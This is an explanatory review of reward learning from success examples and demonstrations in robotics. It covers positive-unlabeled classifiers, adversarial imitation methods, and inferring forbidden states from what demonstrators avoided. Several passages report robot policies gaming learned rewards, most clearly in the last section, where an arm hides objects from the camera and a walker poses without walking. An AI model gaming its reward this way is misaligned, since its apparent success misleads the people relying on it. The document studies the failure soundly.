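Other methods pick out unlabeled examples that are almost certainly negative and then train an ordinary classifier. One technique hides some labelled positives among the unlabeled examples as "spies" and treats any unlabeled example that scores below every spy as negative. This works when the classes are far apart, but near misses score much like successes, so the method leaves out the most useful failures.

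Choosing negatives from the wrong part of the ranking can be worse than choosing at random. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) examines an earlier method that treats unlabeled examples in a certain range of ranks as negatives. On most datasets, the chosen examples contained more positives than a random selection would. The method tended to fall further behind one given the true labels when this excess was larger.

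Until recently it was hard to tell which PU methods work best, partly because many developers tuned theirs on a validation set with labelled negatives. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, compared 17 methods using validation sets with only positive and unlabeled examples. If a classifier accepts a share T of the positives and rejects a share U of the unlabeled examples, its accuracy is

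2ηT + U − η

When η is 0.3, this gives 0.54 + 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.84, or 84%, for the classifier that accepts 90% of the photographs and 40% of the snapshots. Wang and colleagues drop the final η, which is the same for every classifier and so doesn't affect which one scores highest.

Their alternative needs no estimate of η. It treats all unlabeled examples as negatives and computes the AUROC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. If η is 0.3, a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.78, but better classifiers still get a higher AUROC on average.

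A classifier can rank examples well and still have a poor threshold. When Wang and colleagues used this second criterion to choose settings for a method called P3MIX-E on CIFAR-10 photographs, the resulting classifier had an AUROC of 92.6% but an accuracy of exactly 50%, because it accepted every image. Used as a yes-or-no reward, it would count every attempt as a success.

Another method, Holistic-PU, scored 81.8% on the same task with settings chosen using the true labels. With settings chosen using the estimated accuracy instead, it scored 50.2% and accepted nearly every image, so its apparent success had depended on labelled negatives.

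Wang and colleagues also found that many earlier comparisons were unfair to some methods. If the owner takes the 60 labelled successes out of the thousand snapshots, the remaining 940 contain 240 successes, or 25.5% instead of 30%. Methods designed for a separate set of positives rely on the unlabeled examples containing the full 30%, and the mismatch grows as the owner labels more. Putting the labelled positives back among the unlabeled examples when computing R_u corrects this. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of the unbiased estimator from 80.2% to 85.9%, and that of the non-negative estimator from 82.0% to 85.5%.

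After this correction, the unbiased estimator, which dates from 2015, was only about a point behind the best method, Dist-PU, at 87.1%. But when Wang and colleagues changed which of the ten classes counted as positive, Dist-PU fell to 72.6%, while the non-negative estimator scored 77.7%. No method was best on every dataset and measure. *PU-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,880 evaluations of 18 methods and also describes trade-offs, between performance and computing resources.

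An owner without labelled failures therefore has no safe default and only an indirect way to choose. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the choice with a pretrained model that needs no tuning for each new dataset. On harder images, missing labels still reduce accuracy considerably. *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues) cites a gap of 14.26% between leading PU methods and ordinary supervised learning on CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes of object. It finds that PU methods fall furthest behind when they have neither extra negatives nor an estimate of quantities such as η.

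## How is a policy trained from examples of success?

A robot that can attempt the task can take its own pictures as it practises, so it doesn't need old snapshots. These pictures are also unlabeled data, since some attempts may succeed. Most methods for training a policy from success examples still treat them as failures, and how well this works depends largely on when the robot collects them.

### A classifier trained once

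The simplest method collects negative examples only at the start. The arm moves at random for a while, and a classifier learns to tell the resulting states from the owner's photographs. The developer then freezes the classifier and trains a policy to reach states the classifier rates highly. Fu and colleagues used this method as a baseline, with equal numbers of successes and random states.

Almost every random state is correctly labelled a failure, but random movement produces few kinds of failure. An arm moving at random hardly ever lifts a cup, so nearly every image in which the cup overlaps the plate comes from the owner, and the classifier can separate the two sets just by checking for that overlap. Once a half-trained policy can lift the cup, it can produce the same overlap by holding the cup between the camera and the plate. Frozen classifiers like those of Singh and colleagues can't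 correct such mistakes, so they will reward this for as long as training lasts.

### Retraining on the policy's own behaviour

The remedy is to keep collecting states as the policy changes. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, did this for demonstrations. Their method, GAIL, trains a discriminator D(s, a), which estimates the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrations and not from the policy. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round.) Training repeats three steps:

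1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator to increase E_demo[log D] + E_policy[log(1 − D)], which means rating demonstrations close to 1 and the policy's behaviour close to 0.
3. Adjust the policy slightly, using −log(1 − D) as its reward.

If the arm starts to hold the cup in front of the plate, those recordings become negatives in the next round and the reward for them falls. The best possible discriminator is

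D = p_demo / (p_demo + p_policy)

where each p is how often that state and action occur. If the hovering cup makes up 40% of the policy's behaviour and never appears in the demonstrations, D is 0. If a proper placement makes up 2% of both, D is 1/2.

Training a discriminator D to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's also avoids the problem that a constant reward fits any set of demonstrations. A constant D is a poor discriminator as long as the two behave differently. Once they behave identically, D is 1/2 everywhere and the reward is constant, but by then the policy has nothing left to learn. The final discriminator may therefore be useless for training a second policy from scratch. Ho and Ermon prove that, with a perfect discriminator, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that reaches zero only when the policy's states and actions occur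 exactly as often as the demonstrator's.

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tests GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, which used a humanoid body, a policy that copied the demonstrated actions never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tested. Copying needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. GAIL needed a lot of practice, about as much as it took to train the expert on the true reward.

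### VICE and its three questions

Fu and colleagues' method, variational inverse control with events (VICE), runs the same loop with success examples in place of demonstrations. Its discriminator has a fixed form,

D = p_θ(s, a) / (p_θ(s, a) + π(a | s))

where p_θ is a learned measure of how well a state and action fit the success examples, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks that action. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p_θ − log π. The first part rewards likely successes, and the second rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

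The loop labels the robot's own successes as negatives, but an ideal discriminator can still score them above failures. If training uses equal numbers of examples and policy states, the discriminator gives 1/2 to a success that the robot reaches as often as it appears in the photographs, and 0 to a failure that never appears in them. But suppose the robot always puts the cup in the exact centre, so that this arrangement makes up 50% of its states and 2% of the photographs. The discriminator then gives the arrangement 0.02 / 0.52, or about 0.04, which can push the policy to abandon one good placement for another.

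Fu and colleagues treat success as an event that may happen at any step, and the developer chooses one of three aims, which they call queries:

- **ALL**: the event should happen at every step, as when a robot balances on a unicycle. The robot earns log p(e_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) at each step, where e_t = 1 means that the event happens at step t.
- **AT**: the event should happen at one chosen step, such as the last. Only that step earns a reward.
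- **ANY**: the event should happen at least once before the episode ends.

ANY suits most tasks with a finished result, but adding up rewards can't express it. It needs its own backup equation, which computes the value of an action from the value of the state that follows:

Q(s_t, a_t) = log( p_t + (1 − p_t) · E[e^V(s_{t+1})] )

Here p_t is the probability that the event happens at step t. Q is the logarithm of the probability that it happens at step t or later, and V is the corresponding value for the next state, before the robot has picked an action. In words, the robot either succeeds now, or doesn't succeed now but does later.

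Suppose one plan gives success probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 over three steps, and another gives 0.5 at every step. ALL multiplies the probabilities, giving 0.009 and 0.125, so the second plan scores higher. ANY gives 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.919 for the first plan and 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 for the second, so the first plan scores higher because it is likely to succeed at the last step. Fu and colleagues tested both queries on a simulated arm throwing a block at a target, using success probabilities they had set by hand. The block's average distance from the target was about the same with ANY (0.61) and ALL (0.59), but at its closest point the block was nearer the target with ANY (0.25) than with ALL (0.36).

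The ANY equation wrongly treats the classifier's uncertainty at each step as an independent chance of success. If the classifier gives a cup beside the plate a 0.1 probability of success, leaving the cup there for 50 steps raises the overall probability to 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, even though the cup has not moved.

The comparison with a fixed classifier used three simulated tasks: steering a point through a maze, walking a four-legged "ant" to a spot 3 metres away, and pushing a cylinder with a robot arm. The learner had between 500 and 10,000 success states per task. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five trials with the ANY query. The last column shows the results for a policy that received a true signal of 1 whenever it was in the goal region.

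| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant finished further from the goal than it started. VICE did better on all three tasks, and on the two harder ones it also beat the true signal, which gives a robot no feedback until it reaches the goal by chance. The ALL query gave VICE almost the same distances (0.20, 0.64 and 0.09), so retraining the classifier mattered much more here than the choice of query.

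### A reward of 1 for demonstrations

Adversarial training is difficult to get right, partly because a discriminator can overfit. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) removes the discriminator and gives the agent a reward of 1 for every step of a demonstration and 0 for everything it does itself. The agent learns from a memory of past experience that already contains the demonstrations, so it can learn that a demonstrated state is valuable before reaching one, and then learn which actions lead there.

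As the agent improves, more good behaviour enters its memory with a reward of 0. SQIL draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations, so the average reward for expert behaviour does not fall below 1/2.

In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues started the car at right angles to the track, a position that did not appear in the demonstrations. SQIL scored 375, compared with 480 for the expert. Copying the demonstrated actions scored −45 and a version of GAIL scored −97, both worse than random driving. From the normal starting position, copying did about as well as SQIL, so SQIL's advantage comes from getting back to states like those in the demonstrations.

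### Predicting whether success will follow

Eysenbach and colleagues also use no separate reward, but start from success examples. Their method, recursive classification of examples, trains a classifier C(s, a) to predict whether taking action a in state s will lead to future success. The ratio C / (1 − C) estimates the probability that the task is solved at a random future step, with nearer steps more likely to be chosen. The best policy under this measure reaches a successful state quickly and stays there.

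Reinforcement learning usually computes such predictions with a Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next. The version here is

C(s_t, a_t) / (1 − C(s_t, a_t)) = (1 − γ) p(e_t = 1 | s_t) + γ E[ C(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) / (1 − C(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})) ]

The term p(e_t = 1 | s_t), the probability that state s_t solves the task, takes the place of the reward. Nobody knows its value, but the success examples can replace it during training. The classifier maximises

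(1 − γ) E_examples[log C] + E_robot[γw log C + log(1 − C)]

where w is the value of C / (1 − C) at the robot's next step. The first term pushes C towards 1 on the success examples, and the last pushes it towards 0 on the robot's own experience. The middle term makes an exception for steps that lead somewhere promising. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the next state has a w of 0.5. The best C for the current step is then 0.495 / 1.495, or about 0.33, which corresponds to a success probability of 0.495. The estimate has moved back one step and lost 1% on the way. Repeating this carries information from the finished placement back to the moment when the arm first reaches for the cup.

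This only works with an assumption about where the examples came from. By Bayes' rule,

p(e = 1 | s) = p_U(s | e = 1) · p_U(e = 1) / p_U(s)

where p_U refers to the user's own behaviour. Suppose 30% of everything the owner does with the cup ends in success, and 2% of the success photographs show a cup near the rim. If the owner put the cup near the rim 1% of the time, 60% of those placements were successes. If it was 4% of the time, only 15% were. The photographs are the same in both cases. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the user visited each state as often as it appears in the robot's data, and they point out that VICE relies on the same assumption without stating it.

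The worst-case version drops this assumption and lets an adversary choose p_U. The adversary gives less weight to success examples that the policy visits often, so the policy does best by reaching many of them, not just the easiest. In a small navigation test with two groups of success examples, the ordinary method went straight to the nearer group when its data were fixed, but eventually visited both when it kept collecting new data. A success that the robot often reaches becomes common in the robot's own data, and the classifier then rates that success lower, much as VICE does with the cup that always lands in the centre.

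They compared their method with VICE, SQIL and several others on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each. It did best on all seven. On some, including hammering a nail and moving an object between bins, no other method made any progress. SQIL came closest, but improved only on the two easiest tasks. Twenty examples were enough for pushing an object, and one was enough for opening a drawer.

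Several of the competing methods were designed for full demonstrations, so a test with success examples alone suits the new method. The new method does badly when the examples include intermediate states from demonstrations, because those states are not successes. It worked with camera images in three simpler tasks. In one, the robot learned to reach objects even though their varying sizes meant it could never reproduce any of the examples exactly. But every method failed on image versions of the harder tasks, and the classifier's probabilities were poorly calibrated even when the policy was good.

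One experiment added the robot's starting positions as labelled failures. This made little difference to hammering and made door opening worse. A likely reason is that the classifier C predicts future success. A starting position is a failure as a final result, but success can follow from it, so 0 is the wrong training target for C.

### Guidance far from success

An accurate classifier can still give a robot no useful guidance early in training. If the robot has never lifted the cup, any boundary between "cup on the table" and "cup on the plate" fits the data perfectly. A classifier trained for long enough will assign a success probability of nearly 0 to everything the robot has done so far, so bringing the cup close to the plate gets no more reward than leaving it alone. *MURAL* shows this in a maze and finds that the usual ways of smoothing a classifier, such as stopping training early,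 can produce rewards that increase toward the wrong place.

Its alternative is conditional normalised maximum likelihood (CNML), which asks how easily each label could be made to fit. To score a state s:

1. Add s to the data as a success, retrain the classifier, and record the probability p₁ that it gives to success.
2. Add s as a failure instead, retrain, and record the probability p₀ that it gives to failure.
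3. Set the reward to p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

If s resembles hundreds of known failures, the classifier still predicts failure after training on one extra example that labels s a success, so the reward is low. If s is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can easily fit either label, so p₁ and p₀ are both close to 1 and the reward is about 1/2.

The formula is simple if the classifier treats every state separately. For a state that appears G times among the success examples and N times in the robot's experience, the reward is

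(G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

A state that the robot has never visited and that isn't among the success examples earns a reward of 1/2. The reward falls to 1/10 after 8 visits and 1/100 after 98, which encourages the robot to try other states. A real classifier also generalises, so states that resemble the successes can keep a higher reward than other states visited equally often. In a task where an arm had to raise a ball, the reward rose smoothly towards the target height before the arm had ever reached it.

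Here an unfamiliar state earns half the maximum reward until the robot has tried it, whereas a conservative boundary treats anything unfamiliar as a failure. Rewarding unfamiliar states is a sensible way to search a simulated maze, but it also rewards the robot the first time it knocks the cup off the table.

Computing the reward exactly is slow because every score requires training two classifiers. Scoring one state took 15 to 21 seconds, so one round of training, with 1,000 new states, would have taken more than four hours. The *MURAL* method instead trains one classifier so that a single small adjustment approximates the full retraining. This cut the time to about 0.009 seconds per state and 39 to 74 seconds per round.

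With 150 success examples per task, *MURAL* outperformed VICE and several exploration methods on seven tasks, all in simulation: two mazes, three with a robot arm, a walking ant and a robot hand. VICE often got stuck where the robot was close to the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of a wall. To separate the effect of exploration from that of generalisation, the experimenters scrambled one maze so that neighbouring positions no longer looked alike. *MURAL* still solved it in most runs, and VICE did not, but *MURAL* did better in the ordinary maze, where similarity to the success examples helps indicate how close the robot is to the goal.

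### What recent systems use instead

These methods led to many more papers. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) calls GAIL perhaps one of the most influential works in its field. But learning from success examples alone remained slow. In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) sped this up by adding examples of simpler tasks, which for the cup robot might include gripping the cup. They also penalised the learner for valuing any state above a success, and reported large efficiency gains on simulated and real robots.

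Several robot systems from 2026 have returned to a fixed classifier, with more help from people. *WoVR+* (2026) trains policies inside a learned simulator and uses a small frozen classifier for each task or stage. Its negatives are the frames before the first success and every frame from failed attempts. Failed attempts at the real task are much more likely than random movements to include a cup that just misses the plate, but someone has to record and label them. *PAKT* (2026), which covers assembly tasks such as inserting a peg, gives a reward of 1 only when its classifier's probability exceeds 0.85. A strict threshold is reasonable when false positives are the greater danger, but it gives the robot no guidance until it succeeds. *VE2VF* (2026) combines a similar yes-or-no reward with human demonstrations and corrections, which provide much of the guidance that *MURAL* tried to get from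 the reward.

Other recent methods also use a graded reward but need attempts to be labelled as successes or failures. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), each attempt gets this label when it ends, and the reward at every earlier step is the estimated probability of eventual success. The method passes this estimate backwards one step at a time, as Eysenbach and colleagues do. Because it has labelled failures, it doesn't need to assume anything about how often the owner visited each state. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) also starts from a signal of whether attempts succeed, and contrasts this with earlier work that starts from a set of successful states.

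A bigger change is the use of large pretrained models. *RoboReward* (2026) notes that earlier learned rewards typically covered a single robot setup. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one general model that takes two images and a written goal, then estimates how much progress the robot has made and whether it has finished. With this reward, the success rate on four real-world tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes.

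Positive examples can be used to adapt a model that already has general knowledge of the world. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) uses three videos of success per task. Its reward can replace a person who presses a key whenever the robot succeeds, although people still step in to guide the robot. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses demonstrations to improve the written prompt of a vision-language model that judges success. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, the policy trained with the improved prompt did about as well as one trained with a hand-written test of success. With the original prompt, the model often accepted failures, and the resulting policy was much weaker.

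## Can a system infer what is forbidden from what demonstrators did not do?

A demonstration also shows what a person passed up. If the person's goal is clear and there was an easier way to reach it, something about the easier way may have been forbidden. Constraint inference uses this idea to infer constraints, which are rules against certain states or actions, however much reward they would bring.

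*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two bridges to the same goal. In a simulator, an agent learns to take the lower bridge because it is quicker. In the real world, a lion is standing on that bridge, so an expert who knows this takes the upper one. An agent that compared the expert's route with the quicker one could learn to avoid the lower bridge without meeting the lion.

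### Ten people take the long way round

Suppose the owner's table is a grid five squares wide and three deep. The cup starts in the bottom left corner, and the plate is in the bottom right. A tray fills the three middle squares of the middle row, leaving a four-step route along the bottom edge and an eight-step route around the far side. Ten people each carry a cup to the plate, and all of them take the eight-step route.

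Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a person chooses a route ξ with probability

P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z

R(ξ) is the route's total reward, here −1 per step. β measures how closely people stick to the best route, and Z is the sum of e^(βR) over all permitted routes. With β = 1 and nothing forbidden, each person takes the long route with probability e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁸), or about 1.8%, and the chance that all ten do is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. If a square on the bottom edge is forbidden, only the long route remains, so the chance is 1, and the demonstrations are about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as they are with nothing forbidden.

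In general, let q be the probability that someone who was free to break a constraint would have done so. If none of N demonstrations breaks it, adding the constraint multiplies their likelihood by

(1 / (1 − q))ᴺ

This is the size principle applied to routes, with better routes weighted more heavily. In the example, q is 98%. If the table had a thousand eight-step routes and still only one four-step route, q would be about 5%, and the ten detours would favour the constraint by only 1.7 to 1.

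### Cheaper routes as hypothetical failures

The ten detours don't show which of the three squares between the cup and the plate are forbidden. It could be any one, any two or all three. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, address this with logic instead of probabilities. If the demonstrator found the best permitted trajectory, every better trajectory that obeys the known rules must contain at least one unsafe state. The learner can therefore generate its own examples of failure without anyone carrying them out, though each label applies to a whole trajectory and doesn't identify which states are unsafe.

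Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling to find trajectories that score better than the demonstration. The method starts from one of these trajectories, changes it by a random amount in a random direction, keeps the result if it still scores better than the demonstration, and repeats. A solver then marks each cell of a grid as 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe). The values of the cells along every demonstration must add up to 0, and those along every better-scoring trajectory must add up to at least 1. If other demonstrations show people setting a cup down on the first and third squares of the bottom edge, the second must be the unsafe one.

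One test of this used a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. The grid has 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible unsafe sets. The table shows how many remain possible after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trajectories only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| With cheaper, unsafe trajectories | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

No further demonstration can distinguish between the last three sets, because no task has a better route that passes through only one of the two doubtful cells.

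Chou and colleagues also prove that a learner can be certain only about an outer layer of the unsafe region, as thick as the longest step the robot can take. To identify one state as unsafe, the learner must know that the rest of the trajectory is safe, so that state has to be within one step of safe ground. Where the region has a long straight edge, the learner may not find even this layer, because a demonstrator moving along the edge is already on the shortest path.

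### Choosing the most likely constraints

Scobee and Sastry rank the possible constraints by likelihood. The best choice rules out as much of the expected behaviour as possible without ruling out any demonstration. Without further limits, that means forbidding everything nobody demonstrated, which is the tightest possible boundary around the examples. They avoid this by considering only small constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature (such as a type of terrain), and adding them greedily:

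1. For each candidate, calculate the share of expected trajectories that would break it.
2. Among the candidates that no demonstration breaks, add the one with the largest share.
3. Recalculate and repeat, stopping when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated behaviour.

They prove that the chosen constraints always rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

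In a simulated nine-by-nine grid, 100 demonstrations were enough to find real constraints of all three kinds. The method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because demonstrators heading for a goal on the right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, the inferred constraints matched the behaviour closely, but many were spurious.

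Scobee and Sastry also learned a reward from people crossing an empty space, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor of the same space. The method marked enough of the obstacle's squares as forbidden to make visits to its other squares unlikely, but it also marked three squares of open floor as forbidden.

### Training a network to recognise constraints

A list of candidate constraints becomes unmanageable when a robot has dozens of joint angles and speeds. Anwar and colleagues replace it with a neural network that estimates whether each state and action is permitted. Training alternates between the policy and the network as in GAIL, except that the policy maximises the known reward within the current constraints. If the policy takes the lower bridge and the experts never do, the network rates that bridge as less likely to be permitted. A penalty on low ratings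 discourages unnecessary constraints.

On two simulated robots with a forbidden region behind the starting point, the new method reached expert performance, but so did a version of GAIL that used the same known reward. The results differed when Anwar and colleagues applied the constraints learned from a four-legged robot to a simpler robot with another task, and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. The new robots matched the experts when trained with the new method's constraints. With those from GAIL, they broke no rules but earned less reward than robots trained without any constraints, apparently because too much was forbidden.

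Lowering the ratings of everything the policy does can also lower the ratings of states the demonstrators visited, because a policy that cuts through one forbidden square may share the rest of its route with them. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, treat the problem as positive-unlabeled learning. The demonstrated states are the positives, and the unlabeled states come from policy trajectories that earn more reward than the demonstration from the same starting point. Each of these trajectories probably breaks a rule somewhere.

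They measure how far each unlabelled state is from the nearest demonstrated ones, treat states beyond a chosen distance as forbidden, and train an ordinary classifier on these and the demonstrations. They avoid methods that assume random labelling because those would require the policy and the demonstrators to visit permitted states about equally often. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) appears to be the first work to apply PU learning to constraints. It instead moves the threshold of an ordinary classifier, much as Elkan and Noto suggest.

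In one test, Peng and Billard gave a simulated robot arm 30 demonstrations that obeyed hidden speed limits. They measured intersection over union, which is the size of the region both truly forbidden and marked as forbidden, divided by the size of the region that is either. Their method scored 0.87, compared with 0.77 for Anwar and colleagues' method. Peng and Billard's policy broke the limits in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for the other policy.

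When the arm had to avoid tall cylinders, the classifier found 94% of the forbidden space, but only 48% of the space it marked was forbidden. The policy violated the constraint in under 0.5% of steps. But a new task might require some of the allowed space that the classifier marked as forbidden.

The distance threshold largely determines this balance. At a threshold of zero, the system forbids nearly everything that nobody demonstrated. For a simulated cheetah with 18 measurements per state, Peng and Billard set the threshold by guessing that about 80% of the states an unconstrained policy visited were forbidden. This amounts to guessing the class prior, which is no easier to know here than it was for the owner's snapshots.

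### Imagining the shortcuts

Finding a better trajectory usually takes a simulator or risky practice on a real machine. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, need neither. They use the demonstrations to train a model that predicts what each action will do, and then:

1. take 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration and add random noise to the actions, producing 64 variations;
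2. predict where each variation leads and add up its reward, including an estimate of the reward still to come;
3. keep the variations that beat the demonstrator's own actions, and train a network to rate their states as forbidden on average.

The network also learns from the demonstrations, using a standard condition for an optimum under constraints. If a small change to the demonstrated trajectory would have increased the reward, a constraint must have prevented that change.

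In four simulated mazes, the average IoU was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received data that might contain violations. The comparison marked the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden for every method, so it tested whether a method could locate the forbidden region but not whether it could estimate its size.

On five simulated robot tasks, violations were 35% to 97% lower than with ICSDICE. A four-legged robot with a speed limit violated it on 2.8 steps per thousand, compared with 87.5 under ICSDICE. The constraint network was trained only on safe behaviour, but the policies in this test also learned from 200,000 recorded steps of suboptimal behaviour, minus those the network rated unsafe.

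Other recent work changes what the learner infers. *ILCL* (2025) learns rules about the order of events, such as not putting a cup on the plate before wiping it. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) trains a policy that directly evaluates the safety of states, including states outside the demonstrations, without trying to recover the constraints.

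### When a detour has another explanation

Perhaps the spoons are on the far side of the table, and each of the ten people picked one up on the way. If a spoon is worth more than four steps, the long route is best even if nothing is forbidden. Chou and colleagues assume the learner knows the cost of each trajectory, because otherwise it can't tell whether a person was avoiding something or gaining something.

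Zhang and colleagues tested what happens without this knowledge by replacing the true reward with a learned one. Violations rose on all five tasks, in one case from 15.3 to 89.4 steps per thousand. Training the learned reward to match the true reward's slope as well as its value brought violations down again, but that requires knowing that slope.

Inferring constraints is harder when demonstrators have different goals. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* that existing methods typically assume all demonstrators want the same thing. Their method separates shared constraints from individual preferences. With ten demonstrators, it could reveal that only some of them wanted spoons, but a preference that all ten share would still look like a constraint.

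The demonstrators must also be close to optimal. If a demonstration's cost may be up to 1 + δ times the minimum, Chou and colleagues can be sure that a trajectory is unsafe only if its cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. Suppose people sometimes take twice as many steps as they need, so δ is 1. The cutoff is then 8 / 2 = 4 steps. The short route is not below that cutoff, so the ten detours don't show that it is unsafe. When Chou and colleagues used real people's driving in a simulator, they allowed for costs about 10% above the minimum, and the error was the highest in any of their experiments.

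Habit can produce the same detours as a prohibition. The figure of 280 quadrillion assumes that the ten people chose independently. If nine of them copied the first, only one choice was independent, and the evidence falls to about 56 to 1. Once the first person has gone the long way, copying and a rule both predict that the other nine will too, so their detours can't distinguish between the two. If nobody knows that the short route exists, everyone will also take the long way, whether or not there is a rule.

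Requesting more informative demonstrations can help. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) selects starting points and goals for new demonstrations that should reduce uncertainty about a constraint. For example, the owner could ask someone to move a cup from the first square of the bottom edge to the third, which takes two steps through the second square or ten around the table. Anyone who goes straight through shows that the second square is permitted.

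### Cannot, must not, and too late to stop

A person may also avoid a route because it is physically impossible. Scobee and Sastry deliberately count both kinds of limit as constraints. For example, a car may stay below 100 km/h because of the law, and below a certain acceleration because of its engine. Sometimes a learner needs to know the physical limits. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), a robot infers the limits of another robot it has to work with. In one setting, its error fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight. But a robot that learns from people with short arms may treat the far side of the table as forbidden.

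Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that even ideal constraint inference recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the original rule. That set includes many states where nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose a cart can brake but not steer. If it is travelling at 10 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop. A careful driver at that speed will never be less than 10 metres from a tree ahead. The driving would be the same whether the rule forbade only the collision or every state that makes it inevitable, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish the two rules.

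The inferred constraint gives a useful early warning to a robot that moves like the demonstrator. But a cart with half the braking power needs 20 metres to stop from full speed, and the constraint permits it to be travelling at full speed 15 metres from the tree, where it can no longer avoid the crash.

### Harms that nobody was tempted by

Constraint inference learns only about states that people would have had a reason to visit if they were allowed to. Suppose a hot stove is on the other side of the kitchen, and people would carry a cup across it on only one trip in a million even if nothing forbade it. A thousand safe demonstrations then raise the likelihood of a rule against crossing the stove by a factor of only 1.001. If the owner later asks for a cup from the shelf behind the stove, the shortest path may go straight across it, and the robot will have learned almost no reason to go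 around.

Demonstrations of several tasks help because each task makes different shortcuts attractive. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a multi-task method that looks for a single constraint to explain the experts' behaviour in every task. A robot would learn more about the stove from watching one person walk around it to fetch a cup from behind it than from watching a thousand trips across the table.

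## How do these rewards get exploited or collapse?

Xu and Denil trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red cube on a blue one, using a reward model that scored camera images. The arm learned to hide the objects from the camera, and the model still gave it a high reward. Xu and Denil call such errors reward delusions. They also studied the opposite failure, in which a discriminator distinguishes the demonstrations by irrelevant details and gives everything else a low score, including the policy's real successes.

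### High scores in unfamiliar states

Xu and Denil used three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with an arm, and stacking cubes. They trained a policy on the true reward and saved recordings from every stage of its training. They then fitted a reward model to the true rewards in 50 of these recordings, or 200 for stacking. The recordings included clumsy early attempts, so the model was trained on many low rewards.

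New policies still found states where the model was wrong. The walker posed as if it were walking but stayed in place. The lifting arm moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and its predicted reward stayed high even after it dropped the banana.

A common precaution is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, hoping they won't all make the same mistake. On the walking task this worked better at first, but the policy soon got worse. Xu and Denil think none of the models was reliable in the states the policy had reached. That is likely if the models all learned from the same recordings.

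### When the discriminator recognises the recordings

GAIL and VICE keep retraining the discriminator on the policy's behaviour, so the policy can't exploit the same mistake for long. But this retraining makes the reward more likely to collapse. The optimal discriminator is D = p_E / (p_E + p_π), where p_E and p_π are how often the expert and the policy visit a state. Once these match, D is 1/2 and GAIL's reward of −log(1 − D) is about 0.69 everywhere, which would do no harm if training stopped there. But a real discriminator has a limited number of demonstrations and keeps training to distinguish them from the policy's behaviour.

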